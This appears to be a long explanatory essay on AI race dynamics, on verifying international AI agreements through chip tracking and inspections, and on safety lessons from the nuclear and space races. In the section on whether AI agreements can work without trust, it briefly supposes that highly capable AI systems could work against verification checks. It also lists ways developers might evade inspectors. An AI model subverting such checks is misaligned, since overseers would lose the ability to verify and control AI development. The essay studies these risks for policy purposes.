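Even when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they can stop together on an agreed date. But each is tempted to carry on until it hears that the other has stopped. If the other has stopped, a firm that carries on until it hears loses 56 percent of its value when the average delay is 40 months, but only 31 percent when it is 12 months. Faster news therefore reduces the loss from carrying on, and if both firms carry on until they hear, neither stops. Once the delay falls below seven months, a firm can stop first without losing too much, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow.

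In this example, trust matters more than the speed of detection. If detection takes three months on average, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 56 percent when trust is 8 percent, but is below 0.5 percent when trust is 50 percent. If trust is below about 5 percent, even instant detection doesn't help. These thresholds are low only because the technology is so dangerous. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, firms with instant detection would need trust of about 13 percent.

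### When firms can slow down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months later, firms can change speed at any time and face a hazard only when the leader gets ahead of safety research. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and pacing means advancing at that rate.

Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20 percent, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, the model gives three results:

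- If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, the firms race.
- If it is between 10 and 20 percent, they may either race or pace.
- If it is above 20 percent, pacing can last but constant racing can't.

If two firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress each year, which raises its profits by half of (40 − 20), or 10 percent. When the hazard is below 10 percent, both firms prefer racing, and being able to check on each other makes no difference. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 40, or 20 percent. When the hazard is above 20 percent, a firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between 10 and 20 percent, each firm wants to pace only if the other will. If safety research moved at three quarters of top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

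Monitoring matters most in this middle range. If rivals can see only the AI models a company has released, the company can speed up in secret until its new models come out. In this example, a one-year lag between building and release would give the company a half-year lead, which it would keep even if its rival started racing as soon as it found out.

The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard. If the firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year, the model's formulas give:

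| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Faster detection never makes restraint harder in that paper, because firms are watching for a rival to break the agreed pace and neither doubts that the other is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms wait for evidence that a rival has kept its word. An agreement could reduce that temptation to wait if both sides set up the monitoring before either has to slow down.

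### Knowing how capable a rival is

In the Armstrong model, knowing how capable a rival is (as opposed to whether it is keeping to a limit) can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends that model by letting luck affect who wins. It finds that whether openness about capabilities makes the race safer depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

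Suppose one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety level by 10 percentage points to improve its performance. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent if the race has a decisiveness of 2, to 65 percent if decisiveness is 6, and to 88 percent if it is 20. The main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, compares a race in which both states' capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own. The race with public capabilities is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

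When states can see each other's progress, they compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. Close rivals have more to gain from cutting safety when the race is decisive, so in such races the danger of openness outweighs its benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build long-range missiles to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The case only partly supports their argument, because after discovering its mistake the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

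This model, like Armstrong's, contains no agreements, so its results don't show that inspections are dangerous in decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when states can make agreements, because each can then base its behaviour on what the other does. A state that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety, but if it can see that the rival is keeping to an agreed limit, it has a reason to do the same.

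The best inspection would therefore establish one narrow fact, such as whether a rival has trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing how well its models work. But counting a country's AI chips also reveals roughly how capable its AI could be. That matters little while the agreement holds, but if it collapses, both sides may be in a decisive race and know how close they are.

### What an inspection gives away

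A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must be likely enough to expose cheating that the inspecting side will rely on them, but must not reveal so much that it would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

These requirements can clash. Suppose a state gains 10 points by cheating undetected and loses 5 if it is caught. Inspectors then have to catch more than two thirds of violations to deter it. Suppose they also learn military secrets worth 1 point to their own side for every 10 percentage points of detection, and their side would break the deal to exploit secrets worth more than 5 points. Inspections that catch more than half of violations then reveal too much, so no deal can work. If the sites held half as many secrets, inspections could catch every violation without revealing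 too much.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

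Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. They couldn't agree on limits for armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without inspections.

The problem is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It is also worse when other secrets are kept at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building bombs from it. Producing the material takes a few large plants and is hard to disguise, but bombs could be built at many military bases, and the work could look like ordinary explosives testing.

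They also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. With perfect inspections, a cheater would do no better than in an open race, and keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of racing. The argument assumes that inspections can be made thorough enough, which is the main uncertainty for AI.

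### What inspectors could check in AI

Training a leading AI model takes many specialised chips, usually in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors would have to confirm both that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare and that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

Inspectors can learn something about a known data centre from outside by looking at its electricity use, heat and network traffic, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary. But a busy data centre uses a lot of power whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell these apart, the treaty would allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, because large training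 runs need fast connections between many chips and answering questions usually does not.

Inspectors could also compare an owner's declarations with the total amount of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes using secured chips to check that the declarations are accurate, for example by reproducing the declared work, and power meters to check that the declared work adds up to the expected total. Suppose the meters at a data centre imply 100 million chip-hours in a month and the declared work accounts for 90 million. The missing 10 million would keep about 14,000 chips running all month.

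How precise the checks must be depends on the limit. The common rule in Gan's model would allow companies to put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research. For a company with a million chips, that is 600 chips. An error of 1 percent in the power readings would equal the power use of 10,000 chips. Inspectors could enforce a ban on very large training runs long before they could enforce a rule as tight as Gan's.

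Chips that record their own activity would give inspectors the most detail. But owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough, and the records could expose business or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests analysing the records confidentially, so that inspectors could learn whether an owner had broken a rule without seeing everything the chips had done.

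Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would struggle to find them and should track the chips instead. This works best for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory. Chips sold before tracking began could already be anywhere. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip, which is not obvious.

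Inspections must be frequent as well as thorough. If a secret training run takes three months and inspectors come every six, a run that starts at a random time has an even chance of finishing between visits. Continuous monitoring would close that gap. According to the proposed treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its visits.

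### What inspectors would probably miss

A limit on large training runs doesn't cover small ones, and small runs may become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a run an eighth of the size would be enough after three years. Inspectors can count chips, but algorithms are harder to track because they can fit in a small file or a researcher's memory. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to visit many more sites, including ordinary businesses and universities. Each extra inspection could expose more secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

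Developers could also split a large training run among several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this distributed training as one factor in how many chips inspectors need to watch.

Inspectors can test a model that a company declares, but they learn nothing from the test about models the company has kept back. Rules about declared models therefore depend on finding the undeclared ones, or the chips that trained them.

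Safety effort may be the hardest thing to check. A company could relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and the size of a safety team doesn't show whether its work is good. One alternative is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers only an initial sketch of how states could verify that all frontier development follows one. Inspectors would have to judge how good the argument is, and rival states might disagree.

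This gap is serious because rivals have good reason to care about each other's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's work also adds to the danger. In their model, when neither state knows either side's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, safety levels are up to 45 percent lower if both states contribute equally to the danger than if only the winner does. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, and part of the benefit goes to its rival.

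### Can an AI agreement work without trust?

David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump appointed as his AI adviser, has said that nobody can verify commitments on AI. His case is strong for commitments about algorithms, small training runs or how carefully a company works, but weaker for very large training runs, which need equipment that inspectors can count and measure.

The 2025 proposals are meant to work without relying on anyone's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks, including features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, three layers would miss about 13 percent and all six would miss less than 2 percent. But if one trick could defeat every layer,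 six layers would be no better than one at catching violations that used it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand highly capable AI systems working against them. An agreement that works for today's AI could therefore become less reliable as models grow more capable.

Much of the technology also still needs work, and the treaty proposal would set up a technical body to develop better ways to monitor chips. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Sacks is therefore closer to right about what inspectors can do now than about what they could do after several years of development.

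Rivals would still need some kinds of trust even if they had good tools for checking on each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that trust is unnecessary when monitoring is good enough for each side to detect cheating and respond to it at once. But in *Racing to Ruin*, even instant detection fails to prevent a race if firms think their rival will race whatever they do. Inspections only show whether a rival is keeping its promise now, so each side would still have to judge for itself how the other would respond to restraint.

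The proposed treaty would let its executive council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. That would allow a fast response to cheating, but a state that relied on those chips for its economy or armed forces would worry about who could disable them, especially in a crisis.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Before either country accepts a limit, the talks could settle practical questions such as which chips to count and how large a training run must be to require inspection. The two countries could also test monitoring equipment in a few civilian data centres, where a mistake would expose fewer secrets. The announcement alone doesn't give either country a way to inspect the other.

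## Did the race for nuclear weapons make them less safe?

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some limits on nuclear weapons without trusting each other, but only after years of competing to build them. That competition grew out of an earlier race, in which the Allies tried to get the bomb before Nazi Germany. Both races involved serious dangers. To judge how much of the danger competition caused, we need to ask what a country with no rival would have done.

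### The race against Germany

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that Einstein's letters named Carl von Weizsäcker, a German physicist close to his government, who would have known such a weapon was possible. By then the German army had begun its own nuclear research.

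The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, formally began in August 1942. That year the German army, which no longer expected a bomb in time to affect the war, handed its research over to a civilian council. The Allies didn't know that Germany was scaling back as they began their greatest effort.

From late 1943 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos searched Europe for German nuclear research. Papers it seized in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. In April 1945 the mission found a German experimental reactor in a rock cellar at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, something American scientists had achieved in December 1942.

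In the Armstrong model, a leader this far ahead could take every precaution and still win. For most of the war the Allies didn't know they had such a lead, and when they found out, they didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 because he concluded that Germany would not have a bomb, but most of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb on 16 July.

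The Manhattan Project began because of fear of Germany, but it continued for other reasons. One was that Japan was still fighting. According to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), the project's political leaders had always wanted a weapon powerful enough to end the war, and they hoped it might also limit later conflicts. American officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union as their next rival, and they decided to bomb German nuclear sites to keep the technology from it. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reports that Stalin had given his nuclear programme a lower priority after the German invasion of 1941, but ordered its rapid expansion after the Potsdam Conference in 1945.

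### Could the first bomb have set the atmosphere on fire?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Robert Oppenheimer, later the project's scientific director, travelled to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who led its research in Chicago. Compton recalled that they agreed further experiments were needed to rule it out.

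The physicist Hans Bethe then estimated that the first bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But before the first test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast the air loses energy by giving off X-rays. A classified 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If the factor is 2, the air loses energy twice as fast as fusion supplies it, so the reaction dies out. The three scientists found that losses always exceeded gains, even when they assumed fusion was more likely than they had reason to expect. However, the safety factor fell at higher temperatures, and they called for more work because the experimental evidence was unsatisfactory. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an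 accelerator to take the missing measurements and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of ignition at slightly less than one in three million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives that figure, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces another version, three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe rejected the number and the idea of giving odds because he considered ignition "simply impossible". The later measurements support him, but in 1945 he was relying on a calculation whose main input nobody had measured.

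If Compton did set such a limit, it was very strict. Suppose building the bomb lowers the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point, and such a victory would be half as bad as igniting the atmosphere (an enmity of 0.5). Building the bomb is then worthwhile if the risk of ignition is below 0.5 percent, which is 15,000 times Compton's figure. According to Horgan, Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

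The scientists took the danger seriously, and it would have killed them along with everyone else. But checking for it occupied only a few theorists, so they never had to choose between caution and speed. The experiments that might have delayed the test came several years after it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it reached 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September of liver disease that the radiation may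 have made worse.

Without the Soviet Union as a rival, the United States would probably not have tested a bomb as large as Castle Bravo in 1954. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, President Truman sped up work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his scientific advisers, who saw no military use for a weapon that large. Ivy Mike, the first full-scale American device, tested in 1952, filled a three-story building. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that American scientists then "rushed" to produce designs that could be delivered to a target. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller hydrogen device that could be made into a bomb carried by aircraft. The United States responded with an emergency programme to build a deliverable weapon as soon as possible, and Bravo became its most important test.

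Rivalry doesn't explain why people were still on the nearby atolls in 1954, though. The two countries were also racing in 1952, when planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before the Ivy Mike test. That test yielded 10.4 megatons, but instruments found surprisingly little fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet write that this misleading result, together with budget cuts, led the planners of the 1954 tests to avoid evacuations if they could.

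The unexpected yield also mattered less than it seems. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message sent eleven days before the test that allowed for up to 15 megatons in safety planning. They argue that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its expected yield, because the forecasters had underestimated fallout from the upper atmosphere.

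Where the scientists fired the device made a large difference. Bravo needed long measuring pipes on solid ground, so they fired it on a reef, and it threw up heavy coral debris that soon fell back to earth. They fired several later bombs from barges. The figures below give the radiation dose for someone who had stayed on Rongelap, an atoll about 125 miles from the Bravo site:

| Test in 1954 | Yield in megatons | Fired from | Dose on Rongelap in roentgens |
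|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | Reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | Barge | 11 |
| Union | 6.9 | Barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | Barge | 1.7 |

Yankee was almost as powerful as Bravo but would have given a resident about 1 percent of the dose. The winds also differed from test to test, so the barges don't account for all of the difference.

The scientists sometimes held back. After Bravo succeeded, they cancelled a test that was ready to fire and might have been even larger, because Bravo had made that device's design obsolete. They also decided against dropping the experimental bombs from aircraft, partly because the planes would have had to take off near Honolulu carrying devices that lacked the safety features of production weapons.

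Competition did more harm through secrecy. The official danger area around the test site was meant to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields and had little to do with radiation. The fishing boat was 14 miles outside it, and its crew had no warning of a test. Competition also kept the tests going after Bravo had shown the danger. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for testing to stop, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could cheat and wipe out the American lead.

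### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first two satellites soon afterward. The CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to the American intelligence estimate that followed, and attributes the controversy to a large gap in information about Soviet missiles.

In 1959 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through satellite photographs himself in January 1961 and found no launchers. In September, after further evidence, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, put the number at 10 to 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the actual number as four.

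The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed and estimated about 50, partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a large missile force. The difference mattered because he believed Soviet missiles seriously threatened American bomber bases, while the other agencies thought the missiles could devastate cities but posed only a limited threat to the bases.

Competition caused this danger, because a country with no rival would have had no missile gap to fear. But correcting the mistake didn't end the American build-up, and the September estimate still predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. It also reported that Soviet engineers were rushing to replace their bulky first missile, and that about half of their 26 test launches of new designs that year had failed.

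### Accidents with armed bombers

Fear of a surprise attack also led the United States to keep some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a strike on their bases could not destroy them all. Three of these aircraft were lost in well-known accidents:

- On 24 January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. An American weapons engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
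- On 17 January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.
- On 21 January 1968 a bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in its bombs detonated and contaminated the ice.

None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Aircraft also crash in peacetime, but a country without an enemy would have little reason to keep hydrogen bombs in the air. Suppose 12 armed bombers are always flying, with one crash per 100,000 flight hours. Together they would fly about 105,000 hours a year and have about one crash. Better training could lower the crash rate, but keeping the bombers on the ground would prevent nearly all of these crashes.

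In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to compare two theories about accidents. The first is that good training and backup systems can make even very dangerous technology safe. The second is that some serious accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and problems spread quickly. Sagan found more support for the second theory in the American nuclear forces, and he warned that backups can create new dangers.

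The bomber that crashed near Thule was one such backup. It was watching a radar station that would give early warning of a Soviet attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. But if the bomber had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, American commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

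The United States stopped flying armed bombers on alert after the Thule crash, although its rivalry with the Soviet Union continued. It could do this partly because it now had missiles in submarines and underground silos, which were harder to destroy in a surprise attack. The rivalry had created the reason for the flights, but the United States could deter an attack in a less dangerous way.

### Why rivals still made their weapons safer

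Nuclear weapons also gained safety features during the Cold War. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command. In 1968 the United States required that a weapon in an accident, such as a plane crash, have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion.

These measures protected the country that took them, whatever its rival did. An accidental explosion would probably have killed the weapon's owners or their allies, and a stolen weapon might have been used against them. Safer electrical systems also did little to make a weapon less effective in war. Locks were a harder choice, because a missing code could stop commanders from using a weapon. A military that fears a surprise attack therefore has a reason to resist locks, even though it wants to prevent accidents.

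During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could make individual weapons safer while building thousands more and keeping them ready to launch. Their race therefore doesn't fit a simple model in which every precaution makes a competitor more likely to lose. But total risk can rise even as each weapon becomes safer. If each weapon becomes a tenth as likely to have an accident but a country has 20 times as many, the expected number of accidents doubles.

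### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Negotiators tried from 1958 to 1963 to ban all nuclear tests (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes an early plan for more than 150 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships, plus special aircraft flights.

Radioactive debris from a test in the atmosphere drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground test can keep its debris in the ground, and its shock waves may look like those of a small earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union rejected such visits as espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

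New research then made underground tests look even harder to detect. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Soviet negotiators thought the Americans were using these findings to block a treaty, while American opponents of a ban cited them as proof that nobody could enforce it. The United States began a large research programme, Project Vela, to improve its seismometers and other means of detection.

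After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the disagreement narrowed to a few inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and the United States lowered its demand from between 10 and 20 to seven, according to Science for Peace (1984), a Canadian group.

The number of inspections mattered. Suppose a year has 100 unexplained tremors, ten of them secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 53 percent chance. Good seismic data would make a small number of visits more useful by helping inspectors choose better sites.

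In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that each side could monitor those places with its own equipment, so a treaty limited to them needed no inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Moscow on 15 July and signed the treaty within a month.

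The treaty reduced fallout, the danger Bravo had made famous. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it did little to limit the superpowers' competition because they could still test underground. But he says it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests more expensive. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, one hundredth of Bravo's yield. Larger explosions produce stronger shock waves, so they are easier to detect.

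### What satellites could count

Satellites later made it possible to limit missiles without inspectors. The 1961 American intelligence estimate already described a Soviet missile base near the town of Yur'ya in detail, with eight launchers in four pairs and support buildings. It also reported that railway lines served the bases and that the Soviet Union was installing anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Such a base took about two years to build, so a satellite had many chances to photograph it.

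In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each relied mainly on its own satellites to check the other, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. As with underground tests, the race continued in the area that was harder to check, and both countries fitted several warheads to many of their missiles. One missile could then threaten several targets.

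### What the case says about the four variables

The nuclear race scores high on military value, but it is less consistent on the other variables:

| Variable | How it applied to nuclear weapons | Does the history isolate its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's share of the prize | The first country had a monopoly for only four years | No |
| Military value | Very high throughout | No, because it hardly varied |
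| Reversibility | Countries could end alerts and tests, but not undo deaths or contamination | No, because other conditions changed too |
| Verifiability | High for atmospheric tests and launchers, low for underground tests and warheads | Partly |

The American nuclear monopoly was weak. In the spring of 1947, the United States had enough nuclear material for only 13 bombs. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly in 1949, which showed that being first had not brought a lasting advantage, yet both countries raced harder. Their fear of falling behind seems to have mattered more than the prize for winning. But the same events changed both the prize and the fear, so we can't use this history to separate their effects.

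The effect of reversibility is also hard to isolate. Scientists spent years studying whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, while the planners of the Bravo test took greater chances with fallout. Scientists may have been more cautious about ignition because it would have been irreversible. But it would also have killed everyone, including the people who took the risk, whereas most of Bravo's victims were islanders and fishermen.

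The evidence on verifiability is better because the same rivals treated two kinds of test differently at the same time. According to the IAEA, in August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice between a ban on all tests, with inspections, and a ban without inspections that exempted underground tests. Inspections were the main difference between the offers, and the rivals agreed only to the ban that did not require them.

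Even this comparison isn't perfect. Atmospheric tests produced more fallout than underground ones, so there was more public pressure to ban them. The partial ban also restricted both militaries less, because they could go on developing weapons underground. And the rivals had paused their tests from 1958 to 1961 without an agreed system of inspections. But that pause ended in a rush of testing, with 178 explosions in 1962 alone, while the partial ban, which each side could check for itself, lasted.

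## What happened in the competitions over spaceflight and biological weapons?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also competed to send people into space and to develop biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. The space race was largely public, and most of its accidents killed only people who worked on it, whereas biological weapons work was secret, and an accident could kill people who did not know the work existed.

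### The launch-pad explosion of 1960

The deadliest early rocket accident involved a missile rather than a spacecraft, but it happened at the launch site in Kazakhstan that Soviet space crews later used. In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first flight of the R-16, a long-range nuclear missile. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, hoped to give Nikita Khrushchev a successful launch in time for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November.

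On 23 October the launch team filled the missile with poisonous, corrosive propellant, which began to leak. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong seals in the fuel lines, so the missile had to fly within two days. The team could not reverse the fuelling. It had no procedure for draining the propellant, and corrosion would have made a drained missile useless for another attempt, so stopping meant losing the missile. The commander of the test range later said that his team had proposed taking the missile off the pad anyway, but its superiors refused.

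The next day Nedelin, who had received at least two calls from the Kremlin, sat less than 20 metres from the missile. Safety rules required everyone without an essential job to leave, but his subordinates couldn't enforce them against him, and about 250 people were near the missile. Half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch that the team had left in the wrong position after a test. The missile's batteries were already on, so the reset fired the upper engine into the full fuel tank below it. RussianSpaceWeb puts the final death toll at 92, including Nedelin. Yangel survived because he had stepped away for a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom hoped to talk him into a delay.

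The inquiry blamed a design fault in the control system and managers who were too confident that the missile was safe. It recommended more tests and better safety measures, but also planned to resume launches in November. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. News of the explosion had become public by December 1960, but the newspapers did not tell the truth until 1989, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*.

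Rivalry with the United States made the missile urgent, but the Soviet Union chose the launch date because of a holiday. The most harmful decision was to let onlookers stay, which gained the Soviet Union nothing in the race because sending them away would not have delayed the launch.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and toxic gases killed all three. NASA, the American space agency, had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at more than three times the pressure it planned to use in orbit, and many materials burn violently in such an atmosphere. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to open even in normal conditions. Once the fire had raised the pressure inside, the crew couldn't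 open it.

NASA's own inquiry, the Apollo 204 Review Board, concluded in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that the test conditions were extremely hazardous and that the organisations in charge had failed to notice. They had no plan for rescuing a crew from a cabin fire, and no fire or medical teams were standing by. The spacecraft contained a lot of flammable material and had badly made wiring.

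Emmanuel Roth had warned in a 1964 study for NASA that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in the cabin, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from a NASA history. Also in 1964, Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote that the danger was greatest on the launch pad. But NASA classed a test as hazardous only if it involved things like fuel, explosives or altitude chambers. NASA had tested some of the cabin's materials for flammability at the pressure used in orbit but not at the higher pressure used on the pad, Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* reported.

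Critics blamed the fire on President Kennedy's 1961 deadline of landing on the Moon before 1970. The programme was certainly rushed. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished and issued another 623 afterwards. The test teams worked around the clock, with only Christmas and New Year's Day off, and received 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the fire.

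It is harder to show that the hurry caused the fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board found that the late instructions didn't contribute to it. The designers had considered a quick-opening hatch but thought the risk of it opening by accident in space outweighed the benefit. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributes the failure to overconfidence after NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a disaster. Four days after the Apollo fire, another fire in a pure-oxygen chamber killed two airmen at an Air Force base in Texas, so the same mistake happened outside the Moon programme.

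The best evidence that the deadline reduced safety came from NASA's head, James Webb. He told the Senate committee in November 1967 that some of the improvements made after the fire used knowledge that NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing as much flammable material as possible from the cabin, which the committee considered the most important change. The deadline therefore seems to have left more flammable material in the cabin, while overconfidence explains why nobody prepared for a fire.

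Soviet secrecy may have contributed to that overconfidence. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died from burns after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed it until the 1980s. American engineers couldn't learn from his death, but they also had not acted on the warnings they already had.

### Soyuz 1

By the spring of 1967 the Soviet Union had not launched a crew for two years, while NASA had flown ten missions in its Gemini programme. Soviet engineers had tested their new spacecraft, Soyuz, three times without a crew, and every test had failed. One ship couldn't orient itself for its return and self-destructed. The rocket carrying another exploded on the launch pad and wrecked it. The third ship came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

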